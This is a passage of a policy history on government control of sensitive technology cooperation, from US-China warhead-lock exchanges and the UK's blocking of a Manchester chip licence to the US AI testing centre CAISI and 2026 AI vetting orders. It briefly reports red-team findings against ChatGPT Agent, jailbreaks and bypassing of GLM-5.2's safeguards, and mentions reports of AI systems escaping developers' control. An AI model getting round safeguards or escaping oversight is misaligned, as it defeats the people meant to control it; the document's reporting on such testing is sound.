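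A permissive action link (PAL), a lock designed to prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, protects the owner's enemies as well as the owner, since a stolen or misused weapon could hit anyone. American officials publicly described the idea in the early 1960s, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. But a description is much less useful than a working lock. A good lock connects to the parts that arm the warhead, so an engineer explaining how to fit one has to discuss how those parts work, and perhaps how someone might bypass the lock.

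Fear of revealing American designs is therefore a plausible reason for the refusal, though a weaker one for withholding an obsolete lock than a modern one. Details of how a lock worked inside a warhead could still be restricted data, and sharing them would have required a formal agreement under the Atomic Energy Act.

In his 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on experience. He argues that complicated safety technology is hard to hand over as a set of instructions. Scientists have to work closely together to transfer it, and they need enough experience with one another to do so without giving away other secrets. The Americans had built up that experience with the Russians but not with the Chinese.

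American and Soviet weapons scientists had worked at each other's test sites in 1988, and had run joint experiments and dozens of small projects before signing an agreement on warheads. The first Chinese workshops took place in fiscal year 1996. Prindle contrasted more than 30 years of American technical work on verifying treaties with about ten years of limited involvement in China. Alexei Sokovishin, of the Moscow institute that worked on TOBOS, made a similar point about Russian dealings with Sandia, saying that the first sensitive project made the next one much easier.

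But officials decide how much experience scientists can get. Washington gave the Russian programme more money and a wider range of subjects than the Chinese one, so the lack of shared experience with China partly resulted from earlier decisions. Lack of experience also works better as an explanation for a modern lock than for a simple old one, which wouldn't need years of joint work.

The remaining explanation is domestic politics. An official who approved a lock for Chinese warheads could expect Congress to ask why he was helping China's nuclear forces, and would get little credit for preventing an accident. The events of 1999 make this easy to believe, but they are poor evidence about the years before 1998, when the administration was still expanding its contacts with China and the House had not yet set up its committee.

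Ding's account most convincingly explains why the two exchanges differed as a whole, but secrecy alone may explain the outcome for the lock. The agreement with Russia covered protection by external means, so it gave American scientists no general permission to help with devices inside Russian warheads. The comparison would look very different if China had asked for containers and railway cars.

### The Cox report and the end of the exchange

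In June 1998, the House set up a select committee, chaired by California Republican Christopher Cox, to investigate technology transfers to China. In its public report of May 1999, the committee alleged that China had stolen information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads, including the W-88, which is used on submarine missiles. It also treated contacts between American and Chinese laboratories as one way China had obtained secrets.

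According to the committee, the W-88 information was lost before the exchange with China began, so the exchange can't have caused the loss. The claim about scientific contacts is harder to dismiss. In April 1999, a damage assessment by the US intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and had probably used it to speed up its programme. The agencies listed contact with foreign scientists, conferences, published material and China's own research among its other sources, but couldn't determine how much each source had contributed.

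Michael May, a former director of Livermore, edited a critical assessment of the report, published in December 1999. Its contributors found some of the committee's language inflammatory, some relevant facts wrong, and several conclusions unwarranted. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* disputes the suggestion that weapons scientists had been meeting without controls during the laboratory exchange. It argues that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning and that the benefits were only starting to arrive when the programme was suspended.

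Both sides of this argument had a stake in it. May had run one of the laboratories whose security was in question, and Hecker, who still rejects the belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through "grand theft", was director of Los Alamos for much of the period. The existence of controls also doesn't prove that nothing leaked. But the record shows that the interagency group existed, which makes it hard to argue that the scientists were unsupervised. The government had never firmly assessed what the laboratories' foreign contacts gained and what they risked, and such an assessment would have helped it answer the committee.

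The United States suspended the exchange because of the committee's allegations. China had its own reason to withdraw that month, because American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, during the Kosovo war. It broke off official arms control talks in response. A project to track nuclear shipments, which China had agreed to start in November 1998, had barely had time to begin.

The government held Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, in jail for nine months, but its espionage case collapsed in 2000 and he pleaded guilty to a single charge of mishandling secret data. The exchange did not resume when he was released. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policies, was still calling for the laboratories to restart it, beginning with less sensitive work.

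Some cooperation took place through other channels. Stanford University ran technical projects with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). The American and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016. Official engagement has since stopped, but experts from both countries met at the centre for unofficial talks in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped host them.

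### The breakdown with Russia in 2014

In September 2013, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz signed an agreement with Russia in Vienna that covered nuclear energy, research and security, The Moscow Times reported in *U.S., Russia Expand Civilian Nuclear Pact*. The agreement offered laboratories in both countries a legal basis for fundamental research that had been difficult to fit under the old warhead agreement.

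The Ukraine crisis began five months later. Washington put the new agreement on hold and suspended a joint government working group on nuclear energy and security, according to The Stanley Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Security Policy* (2015). Both governments stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists and kept them from attending each other's conferences.

Hecker's *Epilogue* describes a disagreement between Washington and Moscow over which joint work should continue. Washington was willing to continue security work but withheld approval for science and nuclear energy projects. Moscow wanted those projects but had lost interest in security work at its own nuclear sites. Each government treated the cooperation it was withholding as a favour to the other.

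Washington had reversed its position of 1992, when it approved scientific cooperation and held back security work. Sanctions were meant to hurt Russia, so American officials withheld the science, which Russia valued, and tried to keep the security work, which made theft of nuclear material less likely. But that work required Russia to let foreigners ask about weaknesses at its sites, and Russia could by then pay for its own guards and fences. Without the scientific cooperation, it had little reason to accept the security work. Ryabev had warned an Energy Department official that if only one side benefited, "there would be suspicion".

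Hecker acknowledges that the two governments' different priorities had been weakening cooperation for about a decade before the Ukraine crisis damaged it further. In December 2014, Russian officials told the Americans that most of the remaining joint security work in Russia would end.

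## Britain's block on a University of Manchester licence, 2022

On 20 July 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, Britain's business secretary, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a robot-vision technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The Chinese partner was a company, not a government or state laboratory, and the two countries weren't negotiating over the project. The licence was the first deal the government had blocked under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). The Act sets deadlines for officials and requires the government to publish notice of its final orders. Neither requirement applied to the White House's informal request to AI companies in 2026.

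### When a licence counts as an acquisition

The National Security and Investment Act came into force on 4 January 2022. It lets the government examine "qualifying acquisitions" and, if they threaten national security, attach conditions to them, block them or undo them. Most of the deals it covers are purchases of shares in companies, but it also covers assets, including land, equipment, and ideas, information or techniques that have economic value. The UK Government's guidance for universities, *National Security and Investment Act*, gives designs, source code, algorithms, formulae and trade secrets as examples of this last group.

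A party can acquire an asset without owning it, by becoming able to use it, or to control how others use it, to a greater extent than before. A licence gives the licensee that ability, so it counts as an acquisition even if it is non-exclusive or covers only research use.

The Act covers much ordinary university business. A company that funds a doctorate in return for rights to the results makes a qualifying acquisition, and the government can examine the agreement before the research produces any results. It can also examine a deal between two British parties. A donation falls outside the Act if the donor gets no control over the university's assets. Public funding doesn't exempt a project, and the guidance has no equivalent of the American exemption for fundamental research.

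Scientists who only talk to each other aren't acquiring anything in this sense. *What's next for national* (2022), from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, identified informal collaborations as outside the Act's scope. A researcher could therefore explain a lot to a foreign colleague without triggering a review under the Act, although export controls might still apply.

### Notification and deadlines

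Anyone buying a large enough stake in a company or other organisation in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI and quantum technologies, must notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer may face civil or criminal penalties.

Nobody has to notify the government of an asset deal, even in those 17 fields. A university can choose to notify it to find out whether officials will intervene, mainly because the government can "call in" a deal for a full assessment even after it is completed. The Act generally gives the government five years to do this, but only six months once it becomes aware of the deal. Once it has cleared a deal, it can't reopen the case unless someone gave it false or misleading information.

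The Investment Security Unit, now based in the Cabinet Office, first checks that a notification is complete. The government then has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. It may call a deal in only if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security. After a call-in it has another 30 working days, which it can extend by 45. Any further extension needs the acquirer's agreement. The minister then either clears the deal or makes a final order.

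The two stages and the extension add up to 105 working days, or 21 weeks. A case can take longer because the first check has no fixed limit and the time parties take to answer a formal demand for information doesn't count towards the second stage. In the year to March 2026, the median time from receiving a notification to making a final order was 122 working days, between five and six months, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

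Officials use nearly all the time they have. When they called in a deal after a voluntary notification, they typically did so on the last permitted day. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 69 working days from call-in to final order, out of the 75 available without the acquirer's consent. Even so, a university can plan around a six-month wait, whereas officials in Washington had no deadline for answering the plan for cooperation with Soviet laboratories that Hecker sent them in 1990.

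### The order of July 2022

The Manchester licence covered two vision chips, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7. Unlike an ordinary digital camera, which sends each image to a separate processor, a SCAMP chip has a small processor at every pixel and does much of the analysis inside the sensor. This saves time and power, which makes the chip useful for small robots and drones. The researchers had written in a funding proposal, quoted in Alston & Bird's *Sending a signal* (2022), that such navigation systems would find "both civilian and military applications" in reconnaissance and search and rescue.

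Bray reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing Infinite Vision made 3D rendering technology for architectural design, multimedia displays and animation. The licence would have let it develop, test, manufacture and sell products based on the chips. The two parties had already made the agreement when Kwarteng stopped the transfer.

The UK Government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) gives the public explanation in seven short paragraphs. Kwarteng considered that the technology had civilian and military uses, that it could help build "defence or technological capabilities" that might threaten Britain, and that the risk would arise when the company received it. He called the order necessary and proportionate. The notice does not allege that the company had ties to the Chinese military, describe a weapon that might use the chips, or explain why a licence with conditions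 would have been too risky.

The same reasons could justify blocking the sale of almost any good, small sensor to almost any Chinese company. Officials may have had intelligence about this one that they couldn't publish. They also had a practical reason to act before the transfer, because a government can't take back knowledge of how to build a chip the way it can order a company to sell shares it has bought.

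The university told the Financial Times that it had "voluntarily referred" the agreement to the government, according to Alston & Bird. It had no legal duty to do so, and officials might otherwise not have learned of the licence.

The government doesn't have to publish anything about a case before it makes a final order, and the notice doesn't give the date of the referral. The formal review can't have taken more than six and a half months, because the Act had been in force for only that long.

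The order bound the university as well as the company. In January 2023 the government changed it to clarify the university's obligations regarding its own employees and to let the university share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed (UK Government, *Publication of notice of final order variation*, 2023). The licence to the Beijing company remained blocked. The change suggests that the original wording had caused problems for the laboratory's other work, though the government didn't say so.

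### Challenging a decision

A university or company bound by a final order can ask the government to change or revoke it. The government must keep its orders under review, but it can ignore a request if circumstances haven't materially changed. In 2025–26 it changed three orders and revoked two.

The other route is judicial review, which the Act normally requires parties to apply for within 28 days. The judge considers whether the minister acted lawfully and doesn't decide the security question afresh. Two investors, LetterOne and FTDI Holding, sought judicial review after the government ordered them to undo completed deals, and both lost in the High Court. Addleshaw Goddard's *Increase in ISU activity* concludes that the government's wide discretion and its power to withhold sensitive information make a successful challenge "incredibly difficult". Officials give the minister their detailed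 assessment in internal documents, but describe their concerns to the parties only in very general terms.

An American company refused an export licence is entitled to more specific reasons, as far as secrecy allows, than a British university whose licence is blocked, but it has little access to the courts. The university can get a hearing more easily, but may not know enough about the case against it to argue its side well.

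### Notifications, call-ins and orders in 2025–26

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before. Of these, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary, and 42 were requests to validate deals that the parties had already completed without approval. The government called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. It made nine final orders, down from 17 a year earlier. Eight let deals proceed with conditions and one blocked a deal.

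A Chinese partner makes a full assessment much more likely. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese-linked acquirers accounted for 2 percent of accepted notifications but 30 percent of call-ins. That works out at about 25 notifications and 18 call-ins, against roughly 890 notifications and 31 call-ins for British-linked acquirers. The comparison is rough because some call-ins involved deals that nobody had notified. Clifford Chance argues that the acquirer's origin doesn't determine the outcome, since British-linked acquirers accounted for more call-ins and final orders than those from anywhere else, but they also made far more notifications.

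Even in Chinese-linked cases, a full assessment doesn't usually end in a refusal. About 14 of these cases ended that year without an order, including one that the parties abandoned, and three ended with an order.

The government doesn't publish a separate total for universities. Knights' *The NSIA Annual Report* notes that call-ins in higher education continued in 2025–26. The UK Government's report for the previous year, *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025), mentions academic research in higher education among the fields with call-ins but doesn't say how many there were.

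The 2024–25 figures for voluntary notifications are a better guide to what a university can expect, because it would notify the government of its licences voluntarily. Officials called in 20 of the 120 voluntary notifications they reviewed that year (17 percent), compared with 28 of 912 mandatory ones (3 percent). Part of the gap must come from who chooses to notify, since a university with no worries about a deal has little reason to tell the government about it.

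### Costs to universities and benefits to security

HEPI's *A primer on the National Security and Investment Act* (2022) uses an invented example to show why a university might regret notifying the government of its deals. Suppose it reports ten deals and the government blocks seven. Officials would have found and undone five of those anyway, so the university has lost two deals it could have kept by not reporting them.

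Undoing a deal is usually worse than blocking it, because the partners may already have hired people and spent the money, but the example treats the two as equally bad. The government would also see the two extra blocks as a benefit, if they were justified. Still, the Act relies on universities to volunteer information that may cost them income, and without it officials might well have missed Manchester's licence. The case doesn't seem to have discouraged notification in general, since voluntary notifications rose from 134 to 147 in the latest year, but that total covers the whole economy.

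Universities also complained that they couldn't tell which agreements the Act covered. The government responded in May 2024 with new guidance containing ten worked examples, one of several changes that addressed points raised in a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *National Security and Investment Act*. The examples clarify what counts as an acquisition, but they are less useful for predicting which acquisitions will worry officials. A university needs to know that before it spends months negotiating a licence.

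The government says it is protecting British research from hostile use while leaving most investment alone. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer about foreign investment in university spin-out companies, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universities* (2026), junior science minister Kanishka Narayan said the government would "not hesitate" to use its powers to protect national security wherever it identified concerns. Officials cleared more than 95 percent of notified deals at the first stage, which supports the claim that most investment is left alone. Outsiders can't check whether the government is protecting research from hostile use, because it doesn't publish its evidence and nobody can observe what a blocked company would have done.

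The strongest argument for blocking the Manchester licence is that permission to manufacture the chips could have given the company designs and expert help that it couldn't get from published papers. The research team had published papers on the technology for years, so the order couldn't keep its basic principles secret. But Ding's point about warhead locks, that complicated technology is hard to hand over as written instructions, also applies to the chips.

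### The Research Collaboration Advice Team

Universities can also seek advice before they sign an agreement. The government set up the Research Collaboration Advice Team in 2021, and the team began advising universities in March 2022, four months before the Manchester order. By March 2026 it had 19 staff and had worked with more than 155 institutions on over 500 cases, according to the UK Government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). Universities raised most of the cases that needed detailed advice. The team also helps with export controls, which are a separate system in Britain, so a university with clearance under the Act may still need an export licence.

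RCAT "is not an enforcement body", in the words of the UK Government, and works with universities voluntarily. It can't forbid a project or require a university to report one. By contrast, a final order legally binds the parties. The government must publish notice of a final order, while RCAT's advice is confidential. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the business department said it had no plans to publish the outcomes of requests or the countries involved, because it needed to keep universities' confidence.

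Large research universities seem to like the arrangement. Their association, the Russell Group, called more support for the team "a really positive move" in *Research Security*. A university that asks early can remove the sensitive part of a project or choose another partner, which is much harder once it has signed a contract.

But a university may also drop a deal after a government adviser tells it that the partner looks risky, knowing that ministers could call the deal in later. No minister has then made a decision, so there is no order to publish or challenge in court. The annual reports don't count these cases, which may outnumber final orders against universities.

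## The White House and the US government's AI testing centre, 2025–2026

Like Britain's research advisers, CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, can't forbid a project. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily. In June 2026 a presidential order let the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI kept testing, but it had little say in what the government did with its findings.

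### What CAISI does for a developer

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the terms in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

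No law requires a developer to sign such an agreement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI's staff. A developer can release a model unchanged after reading CAISI's feedback.

Developers sometimes act quickly on CAISI's findings. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own announcement. The fix depended only on CAISI having access and a contact at OpenAI, not on any legal power or a public report.

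CAISI also works with companies on testing methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to build shared datasets and procedures with NIST for tests in which people deliberately try to make a model fail or help with misuse. Microsoft's reason for involving governments is that they have national-security expertise that companies lack.

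CAISI doesn't need a developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can download. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable downloadable model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

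CAISI compares models on a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). If one model has an even chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91 percent chance.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The safeguards let the model help develop software for breaking into computers, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. GLM-5.2 may have been better than other downloadable Chinese models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. This resistance matters less than it would for a model available only through a company's servers, because people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

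These methods work less well for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent testing, told the Associated Press (AP) that a test might check only whether an agent had booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake it made along the way. There is still no standard procedure for testing how safely agents behave in the real world, according to the AP story, which La Nación ran in full as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

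### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, according to NIST (2025). About a week earlier, Lutnick had said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

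NIST now publishes the unit's mission statement under its newest name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre must make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also assess foreign models and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It therefore tests American companies' products and defends their interests abroad, which could make it reluctant to publish unfavourable results about them.

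The 2025 change preserved the testing agreements under a president who disliked regulation. In spring 2026, White House officials began intervening in how the centre operated.

### The director and the missing announcement

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026. He left four days later after the White House abruptly asked him to resign, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

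The motive for the departure is in doubt. The Wall Street Journal reports that "some officials", whom it doesn't name, attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. As a former Anthropic employee, he also had an obvious conflict of interest in testing the company's models. But officials could have seen that conflict before they appointed him, so it doesn't explain why they changed their minds in four days. Chris Fall took over and stayed a few months.

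In early May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI covering testing before release and research on AI security. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

Transformer reports that the Commerce Department then removed the section of its website describing the agreements and gave no explanation. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while work on an executive order continued. This is plausible, since officials may not have wanted to advertise arrangements that the order was about to change. The removal did little to keep the agreements secret, because Microsoft had announced its own. Neither report claims that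 anyone cancelled the agreements.

### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic's Mythos model had made the order urgent. In April, the company gave the model to only about 50 organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Officials concerned with security wanted to examine such models before release, while others feared that these examinations would become regulation.

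Trump was due to sign an order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports that he told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines before they go on sale.

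Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with a model. The final order gives it up to 30, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, design a voluntary framework and a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. They had 60 days, until 1 August.
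2. A developer that chooses to take part works with the government to find out whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

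As Mondaq reads the order, the 30 days in the fourth step come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer while the partners use it. The step is easy to misread as a limit on the public's wait, and Magnolia Tribune described it as a review of up to a month before public release. The order has no criteria for choosing the partners, who may gain a commercial advantage as well as time to repair their systems.

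The director of NIST, acting for the Commerce Secretary, must be consulted on the framework's design. But according to Lennett's summary, NIST isn't among the bodies the NSA must consult when it decides whether a particular model counts as dangerous. NIST's testing unit could therefore examine a model for months and have no formal say in that decision.

The new procedure is also narrower than CAISI's work. It measures hacking ability, while CAISI's mission includes biological and chemical risks. A company worried that its model could help someone make a pathogen would still have reason to go to CAISI.

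### What developers must do

The order places no legal obligations on developers and rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* lists this limit among the order's most notable features. According to a Mondaq article, the government nevertheless hopes to get much the same result through voluntary participation.

They are probably right, because companies may want government contracts or may fear that refusing will bring something worse. Ten days after Trump signed the order on testing, the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't authorise those restrictions, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer for testing would have noticed them.

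The administration finalised the framework setting the terms of participation in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Clear rules could help developers, as the 1992 ground rules helped the weapons laboratories, but researchers and smaller companies can't plan for rules they haven't seen.

The results are likely to stay secret too. The measuring process is classified, so only people with security clearances can examine it, and the published descriptions of the order don't mention any commitment to a public report. Under CAISI's older agreements, the developer gets feedback, and CAISI was able to share findings with the public and other researchers.

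### The memorandum and the halt to publication

The White House published a national-security memorandum in the same week as the order. According to the Wall Street Journal, its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. CAISI had no legal power to lose, but a memorandum of this kind sets out whom departments should involve, and a unit it omits has to rely on being invited.

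The following week the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. Cairncross heads the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. The newspaper also reported, again from unnamed sources, that some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross for more control, and that others were annoyed because the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

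A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together. She didn't confirm or deny the halt in her quoted statement.

Later events support this account. The Associated Press found that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Transformer, citing two sources familiar with CAISI's role, wrote that testing and research continued. The instruction narrowed CAISI's work but did not end it. CAISI was less able than a company to refuse an informal request, because its staff work for the executive branch.

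Despite the halt, NIST released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, about five weeks after the report. The administration may have lifted the instruction for a time, but it seems more likely that the instruction applied only to American models. Publishing a Chinese model's weaknesses doesn't embarrass an American developer, and this assessment also showed the Chinese model several months behind. CAISI's April evaluation was also of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

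The centre has also published advice, under its new name, on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. NIST's news list doesn't date the advice, but the centre took that name after the July assessment. The advice is useful to developers, but it doesn't tell the public how any particular model performed. The centre's page still features the GLM-5.2 assessment among its news. The centre has therefore resumed some publishing, but there is no sign that it has gone back to publishing assessments regularly.

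### The case for security agencies

Testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network requires realistic targets and knowledge of how skilled attackers work, much of which the government keeps secret. CAISI's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it is better placed to judge whether a model's technique is new or one that spies have used for years.

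Secrecy can also protect the public for a while. If a report describes how a model broke into a common type of system, attackers can read it before the owners fix their systems. The order deals with this by creating a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order largely as a cyber-defence programme.

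CAISI is also small. The Associated Press puts its yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. These comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer flaws, or the companies may not have credited it for flaws it reported.

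### The case for a civilian tester

Developers may be more willing to show an unfinished model to a standards laboratory than to an intelligence agency. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. That fear could limit testing in a voluntary system, because testers can only examine what companies choose to submit.

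OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to get more money and responsibilities. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's testing and its relationships with the leading companies. But CAISI tests OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI has reason to prefer a tester that can't delay its products. OpenAI's support is good evidence that CAISI's feedback is useful to developers, but weaker evidence that CAISI is a sufficient check on them.

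The main benefit of publication for researchers is that they can check for mistakes. A reader who disagrees with the GLM-5.2 assessment can study its methods, download the same model and repeat the tests. Nobody outside government can do that with a classified benchmark. If the NSA's tests missed a type of attack, the people most likely to notice might not have the clearances needed to see the tests.

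The public also has an interest in knowing how dangerous a product is. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions publicly.

Sacks objects to parts of both positions. He and other White House advisers have warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models no matter who runs it. Such a delay is a real drawback, especially if the model would have helped defenders find flaws in their own systems. This objection is stronger against long or open-ended testing than against testing in general.

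The secrecy argument justifies giving the most sensitive hacking tests to the NSA, but not silence about everything else. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of a known model without giving readers instructions for an attack. The government could also announce whether a model had crossed the NSA's threshold while keeping the tests secret, much as the information barrier at Los Alamos gave only a yes or no. Outsiders would still have to trust the test, but they would know its result. CAISI could continue to publish on biological and chemical risks after removing dangerous details.

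### Bills to give CAISI a legal footing

Some members of Congress want to make CAISI harder to sideline. By the summer of 2026, a House committee had worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A House Appropriations Committee spending ceiling prevented a higher figure. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST, have it license private auditors, and require the biggest developers to hire one.

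Transformer argues that a legal mandate would help insulate CAISI from political pressure. It would also make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But CAISI would still be part of the executive branch, and superiors could still tell its staff not to publish. A law requiring publication, except for classified details, would address the events of June 2026 more directly.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

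On 29 September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

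The accord gave developers another kind of tester but didn't settle what the government's testers were for. In November the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also being encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders. The usual answer is that a government tester doesn't depend on the company for income. But under the present agreements CAISI depends on the company for access, so it is only somewhat more independent than a private auditor.

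The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, moved AI policy further towards the security agencies. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, leads the force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a role. By early November the White House had said that Trump had formally established the force and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks.

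Fall had meanwhile resigned, and the head of NIST was also serving as the testing centre's acting director. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News also carried the story, as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity. The story doesn't identify the office, which may or may not be connected to Clayton's force.

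Critics fear the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention, and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The centre had already lost influence while it reported only to the Commerce Department, so distance from the White House hadn't protected it.

The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The centre is still officially part of the Commerce Department and the main contact for industry on testing, but Clayton's force now coordinates the government's dealings with the same companies.

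## The US order on foreign access to two Anthropic models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary system for testing new AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and made several promises to the government. That summer, the administration also influenced which companies could use other new models first, mostly through requests with no legal force.

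### The release of 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. It made Fable 5 available to the public with safeguards that block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and networks. About 200 organisations, including the US government, already had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, through that programme, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

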